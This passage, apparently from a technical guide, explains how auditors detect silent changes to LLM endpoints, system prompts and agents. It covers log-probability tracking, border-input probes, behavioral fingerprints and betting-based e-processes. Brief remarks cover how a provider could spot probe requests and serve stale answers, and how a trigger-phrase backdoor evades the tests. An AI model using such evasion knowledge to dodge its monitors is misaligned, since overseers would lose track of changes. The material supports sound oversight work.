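Companies often try a new prompt on a small share of requests first. If one request in 1,000 gets the new prompt, an auditor needs to send 2,995 requests for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once.

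An auditor is more likely to encounter an edit that reaches a larger share of requests, but answers from the old prompt still dilute the difference. In the earlier example, an edit raises the chance of a referral from 20% to 80%. If every request gets the edited prompt, the auditor needs about 12 answers on each date to have an 80% chance of detecting the edit at the 5% cutoff. If only 10% of requests get it, the overall chance of a referral rises from 20% to 26%, and the auditor needs about 800 answers on each date.

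Cai and colleagues measured the same dilution effect with the MMD test. They mixed answers from 8-bit versions of Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B with answers from the full versions. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. Very large samples can partly make up for dilution. Using only word counts, Dima and colleagues could usually detect a 3-percentage-point shift in the mix of two OpenAI models with 11,000 texts, and a 2-point shift with 22,000. Both results concern mixtures of models, so an auditor looking for a partly deployed prompt might need more or fewer answers.

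These calculations assume that the provider chooses between the old and new prompts at random for each request. If it assigns the new prompt by account, an auditor with a single account will get it every time or never, however many questions they send. With 10% of accounts affected, the auditor would need 29 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one has the new prompt. They would then have to compare the accounts with one another, since pooling all the answers would hide the account that differs.

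### Natural-looking questions

A provider that recognized the test questions could answer them differently from other customers' questions. This is harder when the test questions look like ordinary traffic, because the provider can't easily single them out without also changing how it treats real customers. Zhu and colleagues took their questions from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations and sent each one to the endpoint only once, which is much less conspicuous than asking for a continuation of the same Wikipedia fragment ten times in a row.

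An auditor without a local copy of the model can also avoid repeating questions within a session, for example by submitting 100 different loan applications once on each date. The permutation test then swaps the two dates' answers for a random selection of applications and recomputes the difference. If the auditor collected baseline answers to 1,000 applications on the day of the verification, they could use a new set of 100 for each of the next ten checks.

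To make the questions for the loan assistant realistic as well, the auditor could use past applications with the personal details replaced, including each type in roughly the proportion the bank receives. A difference in the answers would then be more likely to reflect a change that affects real applicants.

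## Single-token probes for frequent checks

Hourly checks of many endpoints would be expensive if each check compared whole answers, so an auditor can request only one token instead. To choose that token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on its weights and all the text it has been given. If a provider retrained a model on loan documents, the model's first-token probabilities would probably shift very slightly even for an unrelated prompt such as the letter "x".

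Frequent checks also solve most of the timing problem, because a change that lasts only four days coincides with 96 hourly checks.

### Tracking log probabilities

Some endpoints return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most probable tokens along with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) uses them to detect changes. Its program sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and saves the list of log probabilities.

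The numbers vary a little between requests even if nobody has changed anything. The provider processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests, and may send it to a different graphics chip each time. The program therefore has to compare averages. Suppose an auditor probes the loan assistant's model ten times on the day of the verification and ten times today:

| Possible first token | Average log probability, day of the verification | Average log probability today | Difference |
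|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0.2 |
| "The" | −1.6 | −1.5 | 0.1 |
| "I" | −2.3 | −2.0 | 0.3 |

The test statistic S is the average of the last column, which is 0.2 here:

```
S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|
```

In this formula, n is the number of tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two sets. If a token is missing from one response's list, the program uses the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher.

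The program then runs a permutation test on the 20 responses to calculate how often a random split would give an S of at least 0.2.

In this example, the probability of "It" fell from about 41% to 33%. An auditor who saw only the chosen tokens would need roughly 670 responses on each date for an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% cutoff. With log probabilities, ten responses may be enough, because each one includes the probability itself, with slight noise.

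### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change each method can detect. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 290. They made some versions by training the model further on between 1 and 512 conversations, adjusting either all the weights or, with LoRA, only a small set of added numbers. They made the others by adding random noise to the weights or deleting between 0.1% and 100% of them.

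The measure for each method is its AUC, the probability that the method gives a higher score to a comparison with an altered model than to a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
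| Algebra questions | Scores on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. The 95% confidence intervals for log-probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) overlap. Log-probability tracking was clearly better at detecting small changes, reaching an AUC of 0.9 when the researchers had deleted only 0.1% of the weights. The algebra questions reached that AUC only at about 6%, and Model Equality Testing at 50%. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA training, which changes the weights far less than ordinary training does.

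The $0.14 a year pays for one request an hour, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. One response is not enough for a full test, so the auditor has to pool it with earlier ones and may need several hours to confirm a change. Sending ten new requests every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

### Suspected changes at 189 endpoints

The method is so cheap that Chauvin and colleagues ran it every hour for more than four months in 2025 on 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 responses with the previous 24 and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

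This strict rule keeps false alarms down but misses small changes. It also compares each day only with the day before, so a model that drifted slowly over several weeks might never trigger it. An auditor should therefore also compare new responses with those from the day of the verification.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. They had watched the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, so the average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from zero at three providers to 2.2 a year at Fireworks. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the weights are public.

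Nobody has confirmed these changes. In June and July 2025, the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The count may also be slightly high, because two of the changes appeared on both the free and paid endpoints for the same model. In another case, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens to text.

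A real change can occur without a new model. The monitoring system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* flagged an endpoint run by Parasail in December 2025, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years, but OpenAI's own metadata suggests otherwise. Some of its responses include a `system_fingerprint` field, which is supposed to identify the server configuration that produced the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, 2026) collected 69,600 of these values from six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, always with the same prompt and settings. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different values, even though four of the six were dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed.

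One of them, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, returned 129 different values for the field, although log-probability tracking had found no change in the model between June and December 2025. The two periods don't overlap, so the model might have become less stable in 2026. More likely, the field registers differences between servers that barely affect the answers. An auditor who treated every new value as a change would get constant alarms. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated.

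### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, an ICML 2026 paper by some of the same researchers, introduces a method for these endpoints called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). It uses border inputs, prompts for which two or more possible first output tokens are almost equally likely.

The method relies on how temperature, the setting that controls randomness, affects a tie. The model gives each possible token a score, and the odds between two tokens depend on the gap between their scores:

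```
odds = exp(gap / temperature)
```

Suppose two tokens are tied, and a tiny update to the model then raises one score by 0.01.

| Temperature | Chance of the favored token before the update | Chance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

At temperature 1, an auditor would need a huge number of answers to notice the update. Near temperature zero, border inputs are extremely sensitive probes, because the answers go from an even split between two tokens to the same token almost every time. Ordinary prompts are poor probes at temperature zero because one token already has a clear lead, so the model gives the same answer before and after the update.

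Exact ties are fairly common because computers round the scores, which would otherwise almost never be equal. When two scores are nearly tied, small variations between requests can change which one is higher.

B3IT has two stages. In the initialization stage, a program sends very short random prompts to the endpoint, three times each at temperature zero, and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It then sends each of these prompts 50 more times to record how often each token appears. In the detection stage, which repeats throughout monitoring, the program sends five of these prompts three times each and compares the tokens with the record.

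### How many draws a check needs

Suppose one border input makes the loan assistant's model start with "The" half the time and "A" half the time. Even if nothing has changed, three draws will all give the same token with a probability of 25%:

```
2 × (1/2)³ = 25%
2 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.2%
```

An auditor who used only this prompt and raised an alarm whenever one token was missing would get a false alarm on a quarter of all checks. Ten draws would reduce that to 0.2%. The auditor could instead combine several prompts. With five prompts and three draws each, the probability that every prompt returns the same token in all three of its draws is about 0.1%, if the prompts vary independently. But the probability that at least one prompt does so is 76%, so the auditor shouldn't raise an alarm because of a single prompt.

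B3IT's experiments therefore compute the total variation distance for each of the five prompts and average the results. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares. If the old record is split evenly between "The" and "A" and all three new draws are "The", the distance is 0.5. If two draws are "The" and one is "A", it is about 0.17.

The tokens in a near-tie are not always equally likely. If a prompt gives "The" 90% of the time, three draws all match 73% of the time, so that prompt provides little information on its own. Using several prompts makes the check less dependent on any one of them. In the benchmark, five prompts with ten draws each detected changes better than one prompt with 50 draws.

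### What border inputs detected

In tests on TinyChange with nine models of up to 9 billion parameters, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. The next-best method that used only the answers, a temperature-zero version of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's $2.20 covers a complete 15-request check every hour, so it isn't directly comparable with the $0.14 for a single log-probability request.

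The researchers next tested whether commercial endpoints have border inputs at all. They checked 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one border input on 78% of them and at least five on 69%. They had chosen cheap endpoints, so these shares may not apply to the most expensive commercial models. An earlier search of better-known models found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own endpoint, but none for the same model on Amazon's after almost 15,000 requests. It also found none for Gemini 3 Flash.

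A border input for one model is barely more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model, so the auditor has to search separately for each endpoint and may have to search again after a change. This is a minor problem because the search cost less than a cent per endpoint on average.

Finally, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days in early 2026 and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one from January 29, when the company began sending requests for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 to Ministral 3 14B, a different model about twice the size. A customer who didn't read the changelog could have kept requesting the old model and received answers from the new one. Two other changes, to a DeepSeek model at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may have been similar replacements, since Together AI had redirected the same model a few days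 earlier. The other five remain unexplained.

### How long a verified endpoint stays the same

These rates allow a rough estimate of how long a verification of an endpoint remains current. If changes happen at random and every endpoint has the same rate of 0.86 a year, the probability of no change in a year is

```
exp(−0.86) ≈ 42%
```

After 90 days, the probability would be about 81%. However, the data contradict the assumption of equal rates. At 0.86 changes a year, OpenAI's endpoints should have had about six changes, and the probability of seeing none would have been 0.3%.

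| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Suspected changes | Changes per year | Chance of an unchanged year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 11% |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 | 27% |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 37% |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 41% |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 45% |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 67% |
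| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 | No reliable estimate |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | No reliable estimate |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | No reliable estimate |

A provider with a count of zero may still make changes. OpenAI's record is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.43 changes a year, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an endpoint would have a 65% chance of going a year unchanged. DeepSeek's zero is almost no evidence of stability, because the researchers tracked its one endpoint for only about a month.

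The B3IT study implies a higher rate. It found eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year, though the sample was small and most of the endpoints were cheap. Rates can also differ greatly between providers of the same model. *Behavioral Fingerprints* reports that during monitoring in November 2025, Moonshot's endpoint for its own open-weight model, Kimi K2, stayed stable, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint for the model registered a change.

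An auditor should therefore use the provider's own record where there is one, and treat 42% as a rough figure for an unfamiliar provider. These estimates cover only the endpoint. The bank also edits the loan assistant's prompt, tools and settings, so the whole agent is less likely than the endpoint to stay unchanged for a year.

### Edits to the system prompt

All the changes in TinyChange were to models' weights. An edit to the system prompt should also shift the first token's probabilities, because the system prompt comes before the probe in the model's input. But neither team measured how often its method detects such an edit.

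The closest evidence comes from tests that ask for very short answers. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own favorites. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for things like a random number, color or animal, in four languages. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47. Bruckner used about 120 answers to eight such prompts to check whether an endpoint was serving the advertised model. At the cutoff where the two error rates were equal, the check rejected 10.6% of genuine models and accepted 10.6% of substitutes.

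Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tried a similar test on edited prompts. They asked each model five questions with a fixed set of possible answers, 50 times each, and compared the frequency of each answer with a stored record. Then they kept the model the same and changed its system prompt or settings in up to 26 ways, checking each change 100 times.

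The results depended heavily on the model. With GPT-6 Sol, the test detected five large prompt edits every time, including a new persona and an instruction to prefer the last option. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it missed at least one of the same five edits in all 100 checks. It detected minor changes to Claude's configuration, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, at most 31% of the time. With DeepSeek Flash, it detected edits such as an instruction to answer in lowercase at least 99% of the time.

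These results are encouraging but limited evidence that single-token probes can help an auditor detect prompt edits. Several of the edits told the model how to choose among the options, so they were unusually easy to detect by asking it to choose. Other edits may be harder to detect. For example, raising the loan assistant's debt limit from 40% to 45% would probably not change the number it gives when asked for its favorite. Before relying on such probes, the bank could make a few realistic edits to a test copy of the assistant and see which ones the probes detect.

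Each check cost $0.003 to $0.048, depending on the model. A daily check would cost about $1 to $18 a year, and an hourly one about $26 to $420.

### Endpoints and products that the probes cannot reach

Log-probability tracking works on a minority of endpoints. When Chauvin and colleagues tested 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities.

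Some providers also set a minimum length for answers. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, but not through its own interface. That would raise the yearly cost of hourly log-probability requests from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still low.

Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem. Many newer models work through a problem before they answer, so the first visible token may come after hundreds of others. B3IT can use the first word of the reasoning if the endpoint shows it, but two of the 131 endpoints hid it completely. Some providers ignored Bruckner's request to turn reasoning off. Some models used 40 to 60 tokens to produce a one-word answer without showing any reasoning, and he excluded them because he couldn't tell what had happened before the answer.

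Single-token probes can also be easy to spot. A provider that notices an account sending the letter "x" every hour could keep answering it from the old model or from saved responses. Everyday questions like Bruckner's stand out less.

A single-token probe also can't detect a change that appears only later in an answer. For example, if a provider made its model stop sooner at busy times, the first token could stay the same.

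Finally, a probe sent directly to the model's endpoint bypasses any product built on that model, so it would have missed the 2026 changes to Claude Code. Probes of xAI's developer endpoint would probably also have missed the 2025 edits to Grok's prompt, because xAI made them in the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. If the bank bought its loan assistant from a vendor, it would need to send the probes through the assistant, which might respond only to loan applications.

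## Monitoring every day without accumulating false alarms

Cheap probes let an auditor test an endpoint every hour, but each test is another chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm within a day is

```
1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%
```

Over a year, the 8,760 hourly tests would produce about 438 false alarms even if nobody changed the agent. Staff who had to investigate them all would probably stop taking alarms seriously well before the first real change.

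Researchers make the same mistake when they keep collecting data until a result looks significant. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about it back to a 1940 paper on extrasensory perception, and cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking their results. Monitoring data never stop arriving, and *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that a test designed for a fixed amount of data will eventually raise a false alarm if someone repeats it indefinitely.

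*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applied a standard test with a 5% cutoff after every new observation in two datasets where nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other, even though each run had only about 240 observations.

To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the auditor could use a stricter cutoff of about 0.0000057, which is 5% divided by the 8,760 hourly tests in a year. But a permutation test with 1,000 random divisions can't produce a p-value much below 0.001, so it would never raise an alarm. The auditor would need at least 175,000 divisions for every test. Each test would also be separate from the earlier ones, so an edit that produced mild evidence every hour for a month could go unnoticed.

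### A running bet against "nothing has changed"

An e-process avoids these problems by combining all the evidence so far into one score, which the auditor can check at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above its limit. The score works like a gambler's stake that starts at 1. The auditor repeatedly bets that something has changed, at odds that would be fair if nothing had. The stake grows when the answers favor a change and shrinks when they don't. For a 5% limit over the whole run, the alarm sounds when the stake reaches 20.

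If the stake grew by 20% every round, it would reach the threshold in 17 rounds:

```
1.2¹⁶ ≈ 18.5
1.2¹⁷ ≈ 22.2
```

Suppose the loan assistant referred one borderline application to an underwriter 50% of the time on the day of the verification, in a sample large enough to treat that figure as exact. The auditor now sends the application once a day and bets that an edit has raised the chance of a referral to 80%. Each day, the auditor multiplies the stake by the probability of the answer after such an edit, divided by its probability without one:

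```
"refer":  0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6
"clear":  0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4
```

If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to make money. If the edit has happened, a typical five days bring four referrals and one clear, which multiply the stake by 1.6⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2.6, or about 21% growth a day. The alarm would sound after about 17 days on average, though seven referrals in a row would trigger it within a week.

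The auditor has to choose each bet before seeing the answer, but can base it on all the earlier answers. The auditor should never bet the whole stake, because one wrong guess would reduce it to zero and no later evidence could raise it again. In the example, the auditor always keeps at least 40% of the stake.

This bet would lose money if an edit made referrals rarer. To cover both possibilities, the auditor can put half the stake on more referrals and half on fewer, and add up the results. Ramdas and colleagues show that an average of several valid bets is also valid, as long as the auditor fixes the shares in advance. Here, splitting the stake would delay the alarm by about four days.

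### Ville's inequality

The threshold of 20 comes from a result that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. In words, a gambler who makes only fair bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20. In symbols, if Wₜ is the stake after round t and α is the limit on false alarms, then when nothing has changed

```
P( Wₜ ≥ 1/α for some t ) ≤ α
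```

To see why, suppose the auditor stops betting as soon as the stake reaches 20. The bets are fair, so the average final stake can't be more than the starting stake of 1. If more than 5% of runs ended at 20 or above, those runs alone would bring the average above 20 × 5% = 1.

The limit covers the whole run, however long it lasts. An auditor who wants a 1% limit can raise the threshold to 100, which delays the alarm in the example by about eight days. The limit applies to each bet separately, so a bank that monitored 100 agents with a threshold of 20 could expect up to five false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 100 below 5%, the bank would need a threshold of 2,000 for each agent, and the alarm in the example would take about 41 days.

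### Combining ordinary tests

An auditor who already runs a permutation test every day can convert its p-values into bets. One simple formula is

```
multiplier = 1 / (2 × √p)
```

If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average multiplier is 1. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the stake by about 2.2, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. If the test gave a p-value of 0.2 every day, no single test would come close to a 5% cutoff, but the stake would pass 20 on day 27.

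This works only if each day's test is fair regardless of how the earlier ones turned out. Comparing every day's answers with the same small baseline breaks that condition. If the loan assistant happened to refer unusually few applications on the day of the verification, every later test would lean toward "more referrals", and the stake could grow even if nothing had changed. The auditor can avoid this bias by using a fresh part of the baseline for each test, or reduce it by collecting a large baseline.

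### An auditing test for behavior

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a betting test for a regulator who certified a model and can now reach it only through its endpoint. The regulator collects the certified model's answers in the baseline phase, then sends prompts to the current model in the test phase and compares the two sets of answers.

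The test needs a behavior score between 0 and 1 for each answer. Richter and colleagues mainly used toxicity, which they measured with a tool that estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic. For the loan assistant, the score could be how strict each decision is. For every prompt, the program scores the baseline answer (b) and the current answer (b′), then computes a betting score:

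```
betting score = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)
new stake     = old stake × betting score
```

Here φ is a small neural network that the program trains on earlier pairs to tell baseline answers from current ones. If it scores a baseline answer 0.1 and today's answer −0.1, the stake grows by 20%, before any deduction for the tolerance ε. The network's output stays between −0.5 and 0.5, so the stake never reaches zero. The network learns the direction of the change from the answers, so the auditor doesn't have to guess it. An auditor who wants to detect any change at all sets the tolerance to zero.

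The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They removed each model's safety training by training it on unsafe answers, and saved 10 versions along the way. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the test usually detected these versions within a few hundred prompts. It caught even the versions closest to the original Llama almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. False alarms stayed below 5% when the researchers compared each original model with itself on up to 4,000 prompts.

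They also repeated a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every 25 prompts. For two of the three models, it raised two false alarms in 24 runs (8.3%), while the betting test raised at most one (4.2%) for any model. Because this difference is so small, Li's results are much stronger evidence that repeated testing produces extra false alarms.

The algorithm queries the certified model alongside the current one, which is impossible if the provider has withdrawn the certified model. An auditor can use saved answers instead, but needs a lot of them because none should be used twice. The test also has trouble with changes that affect very few prompts, such as a backdoor that only a secret phrase activates, and with behaviors that are hard to score, such as deception.

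### Choosing the tolerance

With a tolerance of zero, the test will eventually detect any lasting difference in the scores, including harmless ones. A tolerance above zero reduces the auditor's stake at each prompt, by about 0.4% at ε = 0.0038 and about 7% at ε = 0.076. At the larger tolerance, a stake that would otherwise grow by 20% per prompt needs 29 prompts to reach the threshold instead of 17. If the difference between the models is too small to offset the reduction, the stake shrinks and the test should not raise an alarm.

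The tolerance is on the same scale as the distance between two models, which is the largest average gap that the neural network could produce between their scores. An auditor can therefore set it by measuring the distance for a change that everyone accepts as harmless. Richter and colleagues tried several reference points:

| Reference | Behavior | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with different sampling settings | Toxicity | 0.0038 |
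| Llama 3 8B with worked examples in the prompt | Translation quality | 0.0072 |
| A version of Llama 3 8B trained to refuse less | Toxicity | 0.076 |

They then trained Llama on five groups of tasks, most of them unrelated to toxicity, such as answering math questions. All five versions became more toxic. At a tolerance of 0.0038, the test detected all five in every run, but it stopped detecting them as they raised the tolerance toward 0.076.

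If the tolerance is set from a reference change that is too large, the test can miss a real change. In an experiment with Llama 3 70B, adding worked examples to the prompt improved its translations so much that the tolerance was 0.0604. The test then found no difference between Llama without the examples and a different model, Aya-23-35B, after 600 prompts in each of ten runs. Aya's translation score was almost the same as Llama's with the examples. The test worked as intended, since the researchers had defined a difference of that size as acceptable. But a tolerance limits only the size of a change, and one change can matter much more to a customer than another of the same size.

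The measured distance also depends on the number of answers, and for some altered models it kept rising until the researchers had used all their data. An auditor should therefore measure the tolerance with about as many answers as the test will use, and leave some margin. When the tolerance was close to the estimated distance of one altered model, the test raised false alarms in 3 of 24 runs. This could be chance, since a 5% false-alarm rate would produce three or more about 12% of the time, but the estimated distance could also have been too low.

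On the day of the verification, the bank could measure the distances that harmless and harmful changes produce in the loan assistant's answers. Harmless changes might include correcting a typo or collecting answers at a different time of day. For a harmful change, the bank could raise the debt limit in a test copy from 40% to 45% of income. A suitable tolerance is above the harmless distances and below the harmful one. If the harmful change produces a smaller distance than a harmless one, no tolerance will work, and the bank needs a different score or more applications near the debt limit.

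### Stability Monitor

Stability Monitor, the system described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, applies the same approach to commercial endpoints. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests, repeating a fixed set of prompts many times. Unlike B3IT, it uses the same prompts for every endpoint. It keeps the first token of each answer and converts it into a list of numbers. Together, these lists form a fingerprint, which usually takes less than ten minutes to gather.

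For each prompt, a program computes the energy distance between the new fingerprint and the baseline. This is twice the average distance between tokens from different fingerprints, minus the average distance between tokens within each fingerprint. The program adds up the energy distances for all the prompts and uses a permutation test to turn the total into a p-value. It then combines the p-values from all the fingerprints since the baseline into a running score.

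The developers checked the system on models they ran themselves, with one fingerprint an hour:

| What they changed | Example | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5 0.5B to Qwen3 0.6B | 1 |
| Software that runs the model | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Precision of the weights | Qwen2.5 14B, 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

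The system raised no false alarms. By accumulating weak evidence, it detected the temperature change, but this took 18 hours and 14,400 requests. The developers list system prompts among the possible causes of instability, but none of the five changes they tested was an edit to a system prompt. They made each change after only a few fingerprints, so the results provide little evidence of how well the system would detect a change after months without one.

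The live findings are harder to interpret. Parasail did switch hardware, but the switch may have made no difference to customers, and the system flags even harmless differences. At DeepInfra, fingerprints of Kimi K2 taken a few hours apart kept differing, possibly because the provider was sending requests to a changing mix of machines. An auditor learns almost nothing from a new alarm on an endpoint like that. The developers suggest tracking the share of fingerprints that trigger an alarm, and considering another provider if it stays high.

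### Changes that follow a long quiet period

A fair bet usually loses money when nothing has changed. In the loan example, the average stake stays at 1 only because a few lucky runs offset many losing ones. A typical pair of days has one referral and one clear, which multiplies the stake by 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. After 30 unchanged days, the stake is typically about 0.001, and the auditor has to win back the loss before the alarm can sound.

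Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, describe ways to avoid this delay. One is a version of CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a method that dates from the 1950s. The auditor tops the stake up to 1 before any bet that would otherwise start lower:

```
new stake = multiplier × max(old stake, 1)
```

This is equivalent to opening a new bet every day and following the most successful one. Such a method is called an e-detector.

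The top-ups add money that wasn't won by betting, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. Shin and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that, with a threshold of 1/α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α rounds. With daily checks, a threshold of 20 could therefore mean a false alarm every 20 days on average. To guarantee an average of at least a year between false alarms, an auditor who checks daily needs a threshold of 365, and one who checks hourly needs 8,760.

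An auditor who wants to keep the 5% limit on the whole run can instead divide the original stake among bets that start on different days. For example, half could go to a bet that starts on the first day, a sixth to one on the second, a twelfth to one on the third, and so on. The shares never add up to more than 1. The delay still grows with the length of the quiet period, but much more slowly.

For the edit that raises referrals from 50% to 80%, the average number of days from the edit to the alarm would be roughly as follows. The last two columns give upper limits.

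| Unchanged days before the edit | One bet from the first day | Stake divided among starting days | CUSUM, threshold 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 21 | 32 |
| 30 | 52 | 53 | 32 |
| 90 | 122 | 64 | 32 |
| 365 | 440 | 79 | 32 |

After a year without changes, the single bet would take more than another year to detect the edit. CUSUM is therefore more practical for an agent that may run unchanged for months, if the bank can accept an occasional false alarm.

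In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues tested an e-detector on an AI system that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. They chose this system partly because updates to such products are often unannounced. The e-detector compares each new note with the same stored set of earlier notes. In theory, it is guaranteed to control false alarms only if the stored set is very large, but 30 notes were enough in their experiments.

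On notes from 60 days before and after a known model update, monitors that learned what to look for detected the update faster than monitors with a fixed measure. One version used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the notes. Its questions indicated that doctors made fewer edits to restructure the drafts or remove unnecessary material after the update, and many of the rheumatologists had also reported better-organized notes. But the monitor tracked the doctors' edits as well as the drafts, so a change in the doctors' habits could also have triggered an alarm.

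### Changes in the scoring model

Many monitoring systems use another language model to score the agent's answers, and the provider of that model can also change it without notice. If the scoring model becomes stricter, the loan assistant's scores will fall even though the assistant hasn't changed.

The bank can prevent most such false alarms by saving the baseline answers as well as their scores. Each time it runs the test, it scores both the old and new answers with the current scoring model, so a stricter model lowers both sets of scores.

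Li's method also detects the change in the scoring model. The auditor sets aside a fixed set of answers that people have already scored and regularly has the current scoring model score them again. Because these answers stay the same, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the scoring model. Li used 200 of them, one for every five new answers, and ran separate bets for the agent and the scoring model.

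When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the scoring model, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. It never attributed the change to the system under test, partly because Flash gave slightly higher scores and the bet on the system was only that scores would fall. Stricter scoring instructions were a harder case because they made the system look worse. On the first dataset, the method correctly attributed the change to the scoring model in 110 of 120 runs, but only when it waited for another 300 answers before flagging the system.

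### Keeping the original baseline

After each alarm, Stability Monitor makes the newest fingerprint the baseline for later comparisons. This stops it from reporting the same change again every few hours, but it also lets small changes add up, as does comparing each day only with the day before. Suppose the loan assistant cleared 50% of the test applications on the day of the verification, and the bank accepts any change of up to 5 percentage points. Over the next year, six updates each raise the figure by 4 points. If the bank replaces the baseline after each update, all six pass, and by the end the assistant clears 74% of the applications. If the bank had kept the original baseline, the second update would have exceeded the limit, with a difference of 8 points.

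The bank should therefore keep the original baseline and run two comparisons. Comparing today's answers with those of the most recently accepted version shows whether anything has changed since then. Comparing them with the original baseline shows whether the agent has moved too far from the version the auditors tested. Each comparison needs its own tolerance, and the bank should replace the original baseline only after verifying the agent again.

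The original baseline may have to last for years, so the bank should keep a reserve of saved answers beyond those it needs for the first few months of monitoring. It can also reuse a stored set, as Zhou and colleagues did, if it first uses an unchanged copy of the assistant to check that reuse doesn't cause too many false alarms.

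## Checking the work an agent does

The loan assistant could give the same short answers as on the day of the verification and still do its job differently. Suppose an edit made it fill in the application form without calling the income check first. Its first token, its favorite number and perhaps even its recommendation could stay the same. To notice the change, the bank would have to check which tools the assistant called, in what order, and whether the finished application was correct.

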